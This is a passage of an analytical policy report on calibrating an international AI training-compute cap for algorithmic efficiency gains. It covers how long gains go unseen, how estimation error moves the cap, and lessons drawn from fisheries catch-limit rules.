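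That check only works for models the company releases, and according to Kaplan, Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was one it used internally. Sealed runs would therefore have to be combined with reporting of every large run and inspectors who could test internal models. Inspectors could also confirm that the test run used the company's everyday code, which requires much less knowledge of the recipe than reproducing it.

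## How long would a gain go unseen by outsiders?

Without inspectors inside the companies, a technical body would learn about a more efficient training method only after evidence of it became public. Until then, the published cap would be too high. In recent cases, the detection lag between a developer's first use of a method and the first public evidence of it has ranged from about two months to about a year. Showing that the overall pace of progress had changed took longer.

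### From discovery to evidence

A researcher usually discovers a new method in small experiments. The developer then uses it in a large training run. Outside estimates cited by gw put the length of such a run at three to four months for a company's biggest models. The developer then finishes and releases the model, and outsiders test it. Finally, analysts wait for enough later models to distinguish a lasting change from a single unusually good model.

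The time between discovery and the first large run doesn't count toward the lag, because a method that nobody uses at scale doesn't loosen the cap. The wait for a release has no upper limit, since a developer can keep a model for internal use. Testing is quick for standard benchmarks but slower for the abilities that worry governments most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

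### Four gains and their dates

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla on 29 March 2022. It trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with fewer parameters and more text. In Epoch AI's data, Chinchilla scores 111 on the capability index and Gopher 104, but the intervals around these scores overlap so much that they would not have established a gain on their own. DeepMind released neither model, so outsiders couldn't run their own tests. They learned about the gain because DeepMind published a paper explaining it.

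OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Anyone could see that it scored well, but OpenAI kept its training compute secret. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights that scores higher than o1-preview on the index. Outsiders could then estimate how much compute the method used. Epoch AI estimates that fine-tuning DeepSeek's base model into R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the pretraining compute.

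DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, had the shortest lag. DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024 after a 55-day training run, so the first large use of its methods began by the start of November. The company published the number of training tokens and chip-hours, from which Epoch AI calculates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of the design had been public since May 2024, when DeepSeek released its predecessor, V2.

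Even so, outsiders needed a figure from another company to calculate a multiplier. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released six months earlier, both have time horizons of 18 to 19 minutes, though each estimate could be off by a factor of about two. Epoch AI estimates Claude's training compute at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times DeepSeek's. That estimate relies on a remark about cost in Dario Amodei's essay responding to DeepSeek.

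OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in about February 2026, according to the lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted for METR. OpenAI published the record of those losses on 22 November, nine months later. But the record dates models by release or evaluation. If the first of the improved models took three to four months to train, OpenAI was already using the better methods in October or November 2025, and the lag was about a year.

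In the meantime, outsiders could only argue about whether pretraining was plateauing. Raschka, who had argued since 2025 that it was not, welcomed the record as the first confirmation from a closed developer. Techkoll reports that the capability indices did not show the change. Anthropic took nearly as long to disclose its own, milder acceleration, which began around April 2026. Kaplan published the curve on 4 December and said that companies rarely share such data.

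| Case | First use in a large run | Release or announcement | Outside evidence of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Before March 2022 | 29 March 2022 | Same day, in DeepMind's paper |
| Reasoning models | Before September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | Scores on release; a basis for estimating compute from January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | By early November 2024 | 26 December 2024 | Same day, in DeepSeek's paper |
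| OpenAI's faster fall in loss | Probably late 2025 | From about February 2026 | 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's record |

In three of the four cases, the lag ended when the developer chose to publish, so the dates are a poor guide to how long a gain would stay hidden if its developer wanted to hide it.

### Distinguishing a new trend from a lucky model

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. The newest model in its data came out on 17 December 2025, so Epoch AI reported this at least 20 months after the date it gives for the change.

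To find the break, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that each set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and chose the one with the smallest total squared error, which was 8 April 2024.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, points out that one could use the extra numbers just to fit the last data point perfectly. Analysts therefore use scores that penalise a formula for each extra number. By the two scores Epoch AI calculated, the evidence favours the bent line by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, and the bent line did better in 80 to 90 per cent of them,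 depending on the score. It did not test the bent line against a smooth curve that steepens gradually.

Outsiders would need several later models to detect the gain because individual models scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI's fit implies that a record-setting model typically lands about 3 points above or below it. The gap between the new line and the old one grows by 7 points a year, so after five months it is only about 3 points, no bigger than the usual scatter of a single model.

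Suppose a record-setting model appears every two months, roughly the actual pace since April 2024, and an analyst knows both the old trend and the date it changed. After three models, the estimated speed-up is about 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance). After four models, or eight months, it passes two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. Real analysts know neither the old trend nor the date exactly, so they need longer.

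METR's experience fits this fairly well. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report in March 2025 estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. The report added that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. METR later confirmed the change with more models and put the doubling time at about three and a half months. Outsiders therefore had reason to suspect the change six months after o1-preview, well before they had good evidence for it.

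Even good evidence dates a break only roughly. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released o1-preview, although reasoning models are the most likely cause. This may be because the fitted lines were required to meet, which means they can't show a sudden jump and have to bend early to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, one of them without this requirement, by how well each predicted the next six months from earlier data. On three of four measures, the best curve had one line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. If the change is dated to o1-preview instead of April 2024, Epoch AI's original report came at least 15 months after it.

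The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. A technical body that introduced a new test when the agreement began would also have too little earlier data in its first years.

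An industry-wide trend can also hide a change at one company. No Claude model set a record in Epoch AI's data between March 2024 and December 2025, so a sudden gain at Anthropic in those months would not have affected the trend. nostalgebraist found Anthropic's late-2025 acceleration only by plotting each company's best scores separately. Even then, faster growth in scores doesn't necessarily mean the efficiency multiplier grew faster, because compute may have started growing faster too.

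### What the delay costs

If methods improve g-fold a year and the body's information is m months old, a developer who trains at the published cap uses g^(m/12) times the permitted effective compute. The table shows this factor for delays like those above.

| Age of the estimate | Effective compute relative to the limit, 3-fold gains | Effective compute relative to the limit, 10-fold gains |
|---|---|---|
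| 2 months (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 9 months (OpenAI's loss, from the bend) | 2.3× | 5.6× |
| 12 months (OpenAI's loss, from first use) | 3× | 10× |
| 20 months (Epoch AI's index, from April 2024) | 6.2× | 46× |

With a nine-month lag, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2.3 × 10^24 or 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the body revises the cap only once a year, the estimate is 21 months old just before each revision, and the model's effective compute reaches 6.8 or 56 times the cap.

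The body could remove most of this error while progress was steady. If it knew that its information was nine months old and that methods were improving 3-fold a year, it could set the cap 2.3 times lower from the start. It couldn't correct for a change of pace that it hadn't yet seen. If gains rose from 3-fold to 10-fold a year and the body kept assuming 3-fold, the cap would be about 2.5 times too high after nine months. If a new method brought a sudden jump, the cap would be too high by the full size of the jump as soon as a training run used that method.

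### Would a cap lengthen the delay?

No country has enforced a cap of this kind, so there is no evidence of how one would affect the lag. A cap would probably make the usual trend analysis nearly useless, because Epoch AI's method counts only models that beat all earlier ones, and a cap that works would leave hardly any. The body would instead have to track the least compute anyone needs to reach the permitted level of capability.

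Developers might also release fewer models. In the idealised calculation above, halving the pace to one informative model every four months raises the time needed to pass two standard errors from eight months to twelve.

Secrecy would probably increase too. Anthropic already had METR remove details that might help competitors, and under a recalibrated cap, disclosing a gain would also lower a developer's own limit. DeepSeek's papers and OpenAI's loss record were voluntary, and a company that expected such disclosures to reduce its training compute would have good reason to stop making them.

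Other features of a cap would shorten the lag. Training runs would be smaller, so they would finish sooner. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s takes about a month, compared with three to four months for the largest current runs. The agreement could also require developers to report each large run when it starts, so outsiders wouldn't have to wait for a release. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, developers need approval before any run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could see a new method before anyone used it at scale.

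If the body could test the method against its frozen reference recipe, it wouldn't have to wait for a trend either. The programme of reference runs priced earlier takes about 85 days on 1,000 chips. Over three months, effective compute would rise only 1.3-fold if yearly gains were 3-fold, and 1.8-fold if they were 10-fold. Whether a cap shortens or lengthens the lag therefore depends mostly on whether the reporting duty is enforceable. If developers can evade that duty, the body could know less than the public does now.

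### Earlier signals

Open-weight models are the most useful public signal, because outsiders can estimate their pretraining compute within days of release. Post-training compute is harder to estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored almost as well on the index as OpenAI's o3 from that April. Epoch AI is confident that the base model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it assumes that post-training added anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, so the total could be as high as 6 × 10^24. An open model also shows only what its own developer can do, which may be well short of the best private methods.

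Outsiders can also get warning of gains from the NanoGPT speedrun, because contestants publish their code and anyone can check a record in minutes. Developers later widely adopted Muon, an optimizer that contestants invented for the speedrun. A technical body could have tested Muon at larger scale as soon as the record that used it appeared.

The speedrun is much less useful for estimating the size of gains across the industry. It keeps the training text fixed, which excludes gains from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data accounted for most of the progress it measured in small models. Contestants would also have no reason to adopt methods that help only in large runs, and Davidson notes that some of these do harm at small scale. A stalled speedrun is therefore weak evidence that methods have stopped improving. Research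 papers may cover methods tested at full size, but companies can delay a paper or never publish it.

Staff sometimes reveal a change months before any figures appear. Greg Brockman's remark about OpenAI's Spud model, which gw later matched to the bend in the loss, came about eight months before OpenAI published its record. But outsiders couldn't have estimated the size of the gain from the remark at the time, and they had reason to discount it because executives often praise forthcoming products.

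Companies' formal statements are more informative. About six weeks before METR's November report on Anthropic, the company estimated in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. Mowshowitz argues that people surprised by METR's result should have taken the companies' warnings more seriously. Such statements would justify an early measurement by a technical body, but not a new cap.

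A developer's internal loss record gives the earliest warning, because staff can watch the loss fall during a run. But a single low value can mislead. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.026 lower than o3's, and no lasting acceleration followed. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.5, which came after OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve again, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. An inspector who saw only the losses up to that point might have concluded that OpenAI had just trained another large model. At the 2026 rate, the loss takes three months to fall 0.034 below the old trend, which is not much more than the 0.026 gap in the GPT-4.5 false alarm.

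If developers also reported the training compute for each loss, the body might not need to wait for more models. It could detect a large gain from the first finished run, because that run's loss would fall below the old curve of loss against compute. The body would need to have already fitted that curve at a similar scale.

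## How wide are the error bars, and how far do they move the cap?

An estimate of the efficiency multiplier A can be wrong because it uses too few models, because the compute figures for those models are wrong, or because the method measures something other than the quantity needed to set the cap. Published error bars mostly cover only the first problem. The third is the most serious, and it shows up as disagreement between methods.

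### How an error in A moves the cap

The physical cap is K / A, so if the technical body's estimate of A is twice the true value, the cap is half as high as it should be. Yearly gains multiply, and so do the errors in them. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

ln(cap) = ln K − ln A

An error in ln A causes an error of the same size and opposite sign in the logarithm of the cap. If methods improve by a factor of g₁ in the first year and g₂ in the second, then ln A = ln g₁ + ln g₂, so the error in ln A is the sum of the errors in ln g₁ and ln g₂.

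Suppose the body estimates gains of 3-fold a year, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural logarithms. The true yearly gain then has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 1.5-fold and 6-fold, which is within a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.35), or about 2, of the estimate. After two years, the central multiplier is 9 and the central cap is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The range around both figures depends on how the errors in the two years are related.

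| How the errors behave | Standard deviation of ln A after two years | 95% range for A | 95% range for the cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error both years | 0.70 | 2.3 to 35 | 4.4 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Independent errors | 0.49 | 3.4 to 24 | 2.9 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^22 |
| One direct comparison with the original reference run | 0.35 | 4.5 to 18 | 2.2 × 10^23 to 5.6 × 10^22 |

If the body uses a wrong value for how much extra compute improves capability, every year's estimate will be off in the same direction. Errors from random seeds vary from year to year, so they partly cancel. Over five years, the 95 per cent range extends a factor of 31 either side of the central estimate if the yearly errors are identical, and a factor of 4.6 if they are independent.

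The last row of the table assumes that the body skips the yearly steps and compares the newest recipe directly with the original one, with an error of 0.35. Because this is a single comparison, the error doesn't build up over time.

Under the central cap, a developer at the limit reaches 3.9 times the permitted effective compute if the true multiplier is 35, and a quarter of the permitted amount if it is 2.3.

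### Three kinds of error compared

The table below puts the three kinds of error on the same scale. The figures are approximate, because some published intervals are lopsided.

| Kind of error | Example | Standard deviation of the yearly gain, in logs | 95% range, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise within a method | Scaling law with a time trend, 2024 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Noise within a method | Benchmark prices, GPQA Diamond | 0.45 | 2.4 |
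| Noise within a method | Rosetta Stone, LLaMA 2 family | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Wrong compute figures | Line through 8 models over 28 months | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| Wrong compute figures | Line through 6 models over 7 months | 1.43 | 16 |
| Disagreement between methods | Six central estimates from released models | 1.05 | 7.8 |

A single line through a few models can be far noisier. MIRI's catch-up analysis recalculated each line with one model left out at a time. At a score of 35 on the Intelligence Index, the line through all the models gives a 26-fold yearly gain, but leaving out one particular model raises it to about 9,500-fold.

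The two rows on compute figures use the confidence labels in Epoch AI's database. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these labels describe 90 per cent confidence intervals, so even a "Confident" figure, the top grade, has a standard deviation of about 0.67 in logs. The rows show how errors of that size affect a fitted line if the models are evenly spaced in time and the errors are independent. The effect is modest over 28 months, but over seven months the errors could make a true 3-fold gain look like anything from no progress to nearly 50-fold.

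Errors in compute also bias the line-drawing method, because it selects whichever model has the lowest recorded compute. Suppose ten models were trained with the same compute and all have "Confident" figures. The lowest figure will typically be about 2.8 times too low. As developers release more models at a given level, this error grows and looks like progress. In an early version of MIRI's analysis, a couple of wrong database entries helped push the result to about 200-fold a year.

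The last row of the table compares the central estimates that researchers have derived from released models, which are 2.7, 6, 10, 16, 20 and 57 times a year. Some of their spread is noise, but subtracting a typical amount of noise still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.95. This is larger than the other errors, except for those of lines drawn over a few months. An official body can easily overlook this spread. For instance, the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a single study, so it leaves out the disagreement with other methods.

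For the cap, the effect of this disagreement is enormous. The following table applies three of the published rates for two years.

| Assumed yearly gain | Multiplier after two years | Physical cap (FLOP) | Time to reach the cap on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 11 weeks |
| 10-fold | 100 | 10^22 | 1 week |
| 60-fold | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^20 | Under 5 hours |

The highest cap is 400 times the lowest. In the running example, the top of the 95 per cent range for the cap is at most about 16 times the bottom. The lowest cap is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, so inspectors would have no practical way to enforce that cap.

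### Which errors would more data reduce?

Adding models reduces noise slowly, since halving it takes about four times as many independent observations. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of models, fitting the best attainable scores for earlier generations and checking them against later ones. On four of six tasks, the share of later models falling within the predicted limits was off by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. A very large dataset can therefore make each task's trend quite precise, but the trends can still differ between tasks.

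Larger experiments would reduce extrapolation error. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold, about half the 6,930-fold in the earlier version, because the extrapolated advantage of the transformer fell by about half. Training transformers and the architecture they are compared with at closer to 10^24 FLOP would help establish how large that advantage is.

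Adding more models to the dataset does not correct a biased method. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains one such bias in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing, in smaller experiments, how good their methods are. A developer with excellent methods might use less data because it can already beat its rivals. Because its models do well with little data, the regression underestimates how much extra data helps. It then attributes too much of the overall improvement to the passage of time, which stands in for better methods.

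If developers with better methods also use more data, the bias reverses, and the estimated growth in data efficiency is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true growth of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was +0.5, and as 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent for how loss falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the regression. The ninefold overstatement that Ho acknowledged as possible comes from the ratio between these two figures. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the figures could differ for many other reasons. Resolving the problem requires controlled experiments or an outside event that changes a developer's compute without changing its methods,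 such as a late delivery of chips.

It is also unclear whether the gains would continue if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which

capability = min(A, C) × C

Here A is the quality of the methods and C is training compute. Better methods raise capability only while A is smaller than C. If C is held fixed at a cap, capability can rise no higher than C².

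The paper treats it as conclusively shown that past progress favoured large training runs, which seems too strong given how far the underlying experiments extrapolate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tested whether the benefit of extra compute changed between periods and found no statistically significant change. But its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change, since the standard error of even the basic effect of compute is about 40 per cent of the effect. In the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, formulas that let the effect of scale change over time predicted the data about as well as the formula they chose. More runs at different sizes would answer this question.

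Other disagreements come from definitions, so more data can't settle them. The Rosetta Stone paper, by Ho and colleagues, gets 6-fold a year when it follows the methods behind the most capable models, and 9-fold when it follows the most efficient methods, using the same data and formula. Both definitions are reasonable, but after two years the resulting caps differ by a factor of 2.25.

The required level of performance matters even more. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that the compute needed to label 60 per cent of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months. At 88 per cent accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months. These rates equal yearly efficiency gains of 2.9-fold and about 250,000-fold. Few models reach the higher level, so noise probably explains some of the difference, but the parties still have to choose a level.

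### Combining the estimates

If the body wants a single figure, it could average the published rates. The ordinary average of 3, 10 and 60 is 24, and the geometric mean is 12. After two years, the first gives a cap of 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP and the second gives 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the choice of average alone changes the cap fourfold.

Statisticians often weight each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so that more precise estimates count for more. This works well when the estimates measure the same quantity and their error bars cover every source of error. As an example, we can combine three estimates: 2.7-fold from the 2024 scaling-law study, Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold in Epoch AI's newsletter, and Aaron Scher's overall guess of 20-fold. The 2024 study receives 91 per cent of the weight because its interval is by far the narrowest. The combined estimate is 3.1-fold,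 with a 95 per cent range of 1.7 to 5.7.

That range is much too narrow. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, and its interval doesn't allow for the bias that Whitfill describes. Ho's and Scher's guesses have wide intervals partly because they tried to allow for such problems, but the formula gives them less weight as a result. The estimates also aren't independent. Both guesses draw on the 2024 study, so averaging all three counts some of the same evidence more than once.

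Tadepalli's 2.5-fold average avoids this problem because it weights the estimates by relevance instead of precision. But Tadepalli calculates the uncertainty by averaging the four estimates' own error bars, which ignores how far apart the estimates are. The resulting range excludes one of the four, the rate of about 1.1-fold a year from retraining experiments. Including the disagreement between the estimates would make the spread roughly one and a half times as wide.

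Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One measures pretraining compute at a fixed loss, another is a chief executive's guess, and the third comes from the price of running models, so they don't independently confirm a single rate. A body that averaged them would get a precise-looking figure that doesn't measure any particular quantity.

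It is better to discard estimates of other quantities before averaging. For a cap on training compute that judges finished models by capability, the most relevant central estimates are 6-, 10-, 16- and 20-fold a year. Their geometric mean is about 12-fold, well above the 3-fold in the running example, and the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 0.53. Dividing this by the square root of the number of estimates, as one would if they were independent, would understate the error in the average, because they rely on many of the same models and the same compute database.

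If the error is the same in both years, A is about 140 after two years, with a 95 per cent range of 17 to 1,100. The cap would be between 8.9 × 10^20 and 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so even carefully selected public estimates leave it uncertain by a factor of about 65.

### Is it worse to set the cap too high or too low?

Suppose the body thinks gains of 3-fold and 60-fold a year are equally likely and uses their geometric mean, 13.4-fold. After two years, the cap is 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the true rate is 3-fold, developers can reach only a twentieth of the permitted effective compute. If it is 60-fold, they can reach 20 times the permitted amount. These errors are equal on a log scale but have very different consequences.

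If a cap is too high, someone may train a model the parties meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes creating a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Lowering the cap the following year would prevent more training runs but would not remove the existing model.

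When a cap is too low, developers mostly lose time, because the body can raise it at the next revision and they can train the model then. In the meantime, people go without whatever the model would have done for medicine, science or business, and some of that loss is permanent. Epoch AI's counts of notable models fall substantially as the compute threshold rises, so a cap set too low would also restrict many projects that the parties never meant to cover.

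Barnett, who works at MIRI, recommends erring on the side of caution because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This argument is persuasive when K is close to the level at which models become dangerous, but weaker when the parties have left a large buffer. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 20 times the compute allowed by the running example's cap. If an agreement began with the methods of that time, even a 20-fold overshoot would not allow a model much more capable than one already on the market.

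The buffer shrinks if the same error recurs every year. If gains are really 6-fold a year and the body assumes 3-fold, developers can reach 4 times the permitted effective compute after two years and 32 times after five.

A cap that is too low can also lead to the uncapped training it was meant to prevent. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as people come to depend on AI, and would let them keep using existing models to make it easier. If a government concluded that the body was repeatedly banning harmless models, it might leave the agreement, and its developers would then have no cap.

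## What do fisheries show about setting limits from uncertain estimates?

Governments already set binding catch limits for sea fisheries from very uncertain estimates. Scientists estimate the size of a stock, the population that a government manages as one unit, because nobody can count the fish. Officials then apply a harvest control rule, a formula fixed in advance that turns the estimate into a catch limit. Many of these rules include a safety margin that widens as the estimate becomes more uncertain. A technical body could apply the same kind of margin to its estimate of the physical cap, K / A.

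### From fish samples to a stock estimate

A stock assessment draws mainly on the tonnage that boats catch, yearly surveys in which research vessels trawl the same waters, and the ages of sampled fish, which scientists read from growth rings in the ear bones. The catch and the survey together give a rough idea of the stock's size. If boats take 10,000 tonnes and the survey then finds 10 per cent fewer fish, there were probably about 100,000 tonnes to begin with, provided growth and new young fish made up for natural deaths.

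The ages show how fast the fish are dying. For each age group, scientists use the formula

N₂ = N₁ × e^−(M + F)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers alive in successive years, M is the rate of natural death and F is the rate of death from fishing. If 1,000 five-year-olds become 741 six-year-olds, M + F is 0.3. A computer program simulates the whole population this way over several decades and adjusts the unknown numbers until the simulated catches, surveys and ages match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

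Assessors can rarely determine M from the data, so they often fix it beforehand. In this example, setting M at 0.2 makes F 0.1, while setting it at 0.1 makes F 0.2 and implies that the same catch came from a stock about half as large. A wrong choice shifts the whole estimate without widening its error bars, much as a wrong k does in the Rosetta Stone estimate of efficiency gains.

*A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) measured how much such choices matter on the US west coast. For 17 well-studied stocks, the assessments' own error bars implied a typical error of 18 per cent, but repeated assessments of the same stock varied by 37 per cent. Scientists assessed Pacific whiting 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 million to 5.9 million tonnes. The assessments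 differed in their models, fixed values, data, software, authors and reviewers. Shortspine thornyhead had one of the narrowest error bars, at 9 per cent, but the largest disagreement between assessments.

### The American safety margin

A 2006 US law requires annual catch limits for federally managed fisheries. To set one, scientists first estimate the current stock, project it forward to the year in question and multiply by the fishing rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield in the long run. The result is the overfishing limit. They then subtract a margin for scientific uncertainty to get the acceptable biological catch. Officials set the annual catch limit at or below that figure, going lower for reasons such as conservation goals or poor control over what boats catch. For Pacific cod in 2027, the three figures are 3,200, 1,926 and 1,600 tonnes, according to *Harvest Specifications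 Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) from the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off California, Oregon and Washington.

The method for setting the margin comes from *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels* (2008), which Shertzer, Prager and Williams wrote in response to the new law. They thought it arguably impossible to fish without some risk of overfishing, so they asked officials to choose openly the probability of overfishing they would accept, called P*. In their full method, a computer simulates thousands of possible versions of the stock and adjusts the catch until the share of versions with overfishing equals P*.

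The Pacific council uses a shortcut. It assumes that the true overfishing limit has a 50 per cent chance of being above the estimate, and that the error in the estimate's logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The limit is then

limit = estimate × e^(zσ)

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a probability of P* below it. For P* = 0.45, z is −0.126. With σ = 0.36, the value Ralston and colleagues found from the variation between assessments, the limit is 0.956 of the estimate, a cut of 4.4 per cent.

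Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound because it leaves out errors in the forecast and in the sustainable fishing rate. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) raised σ to 0.5 for stocks with good data, 1.0 for stocks with moderate data and 2.0 for stocks with poor data. The Pacific cod figures fit a σ of 2.0 and a P* of 0.40, which give a cut of 39.8 per cent.

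For the first two groups, σ also grows by 7.5 per cent of its starting value each year after the last assessment. At P* = 0.45, the cut for a stock with good data rises from 6.1 per cent in the first year to 10 per cent in the tenth. Estimates for short-lived species go out of date faster. In one calculation, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2023) increased σ by 31 per cent of its starting value each year.

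The council's scientists set σ and have sole legal authority over the acceptable biological catch. The council chooses P*, which cannot exceed 0.45. That ceiling is lenient compared with the values Shertzer and colleagues tried, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Fishing groups have still asked for relief. A staff report by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) and the national fisheries agency considered raising the ceiling to 0.499, which with σ = 0.5 would shrink the margin from 6.1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The ceiling was still 0.45 in April 2026. But that year, according to PolicyRisk's *Emergency Rule Lets Fishermen Catch More Because Fish Are Thriving*, the federal government raised the limits for three species and temporarily removed a separate precautionary reduction for canary rockfish.

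A new assessment can change a limit by much more than these margins do. The overfishing limit for sablefish was 39,085 tonnes in 2025, and the margin took 6.5 per cent off that. For 2027 the limit is 14,935 tonnes, 62 per cent lower. Part of the fall may reflect a real decline in the stock, but if the 2025 figure was badly wrong, a 6.5 per cent margin made little difference. Over the same two years, the limit for California quillback rockfish rose from 2 tonnes to 13.

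### The same margin on a training cap

In the running example, K / A corresponds to the overfishing limit. After two years of 3-fold gains, the central estimate of the cap is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and σ is 0.7 if the same error recurs in both years. If the parties accept a 25 per cent chance that the cap is too high, z is −0.674 and the margin multiplies the central estimate by 0.62, giving a published cap of about 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

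The 25th percentile would be stricter than most catch limits but not unusual for whales and seals. Ralston and colleagues note that the International Whaling Commission sets its limits close to the 40th percentile. They also note that a method for protecting marine mammals in general starts from the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate.

The table shows the cap for several values of P*. The last column uses σ = 2.1, the spread after two years if the disagreement between published methods counts as error. By coincidence, this is close to the Pacific council's value for stocks with poor data.

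| Accepted chance that the cap is too high (P*) | Cap with σ = 0.7 (FLOP) | Cap with σ = 2.1 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no margin) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 0.45 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^22 |
| 0.40 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 6.5 × 10^22 |
| 0.25 | 6.9 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| 0.10 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^21 |

At P* = 0.45, the cap hardly changes even when σ triples, so a body that copied the west coast ceiling would have almost no protection. At 0.25 or lower, the cap depends heavily on σ, so the body would need a defensible way to set it. The variation between assessments suggests one. The body could ask several teams to estimate A separately and base σ on how far apart their answers are, instead of on the error bars each team reports. This would still miss any error the teams have in common, such as a wrong figure in a shared compute database.

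P* also doesn't measure how far a limit might be exceeded. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* criticises the fisheries version because P* alone doesn't describe all the risks of a control rule. With a cap of 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP and σ = 0.7, a developer at the cap still has a 1 in 40 chance of reaching at least 2.5 times the permitted effective compute.

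The chance of at least one breach grows with the number of years. Shertzer and colleagues point out that if errors are independent from year to year, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − P*)^T. Over five years, that is 76 per cent for P* = 0.25 and 95 per cent for P* = 0.45. If the same bias recurs every year, at least one breach is less likely, but any breach will probably continue.

One attraction of the method is that better data raise the limit. If developers' records let the body cut σ from 0.7 to 0.35, the cap at P* = 0.25 rises from 6.9 × 10^22 to 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer would gain from sharing its records unless they also raised the estimate of A by more than about 27 per cent.

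### The collapse of northern cod

Canada's northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. In spring 1987, government scientists projected that boats could take 293,000 tonnes the following year at the target rate of fishing (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1990). The government allowed 266,000 tonnes, 9 per cent less. The Pacific council's later method would give about the same margin with P* = 0.40 and σ = 0.36. By autumn 1988, the scientists had realised they had overestimated the stock. The government closed the fishery in July 1992 and did not end the moratorium until 2024.

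Many accounts blame the assessors' reliance on commercial catch rates, the tonnage that boats caught per hour of trawling. As the cod declined, those that remained gathered in fewer places, where boats could still fill their nets. A simple formula for this is

catch rate = q × B^β

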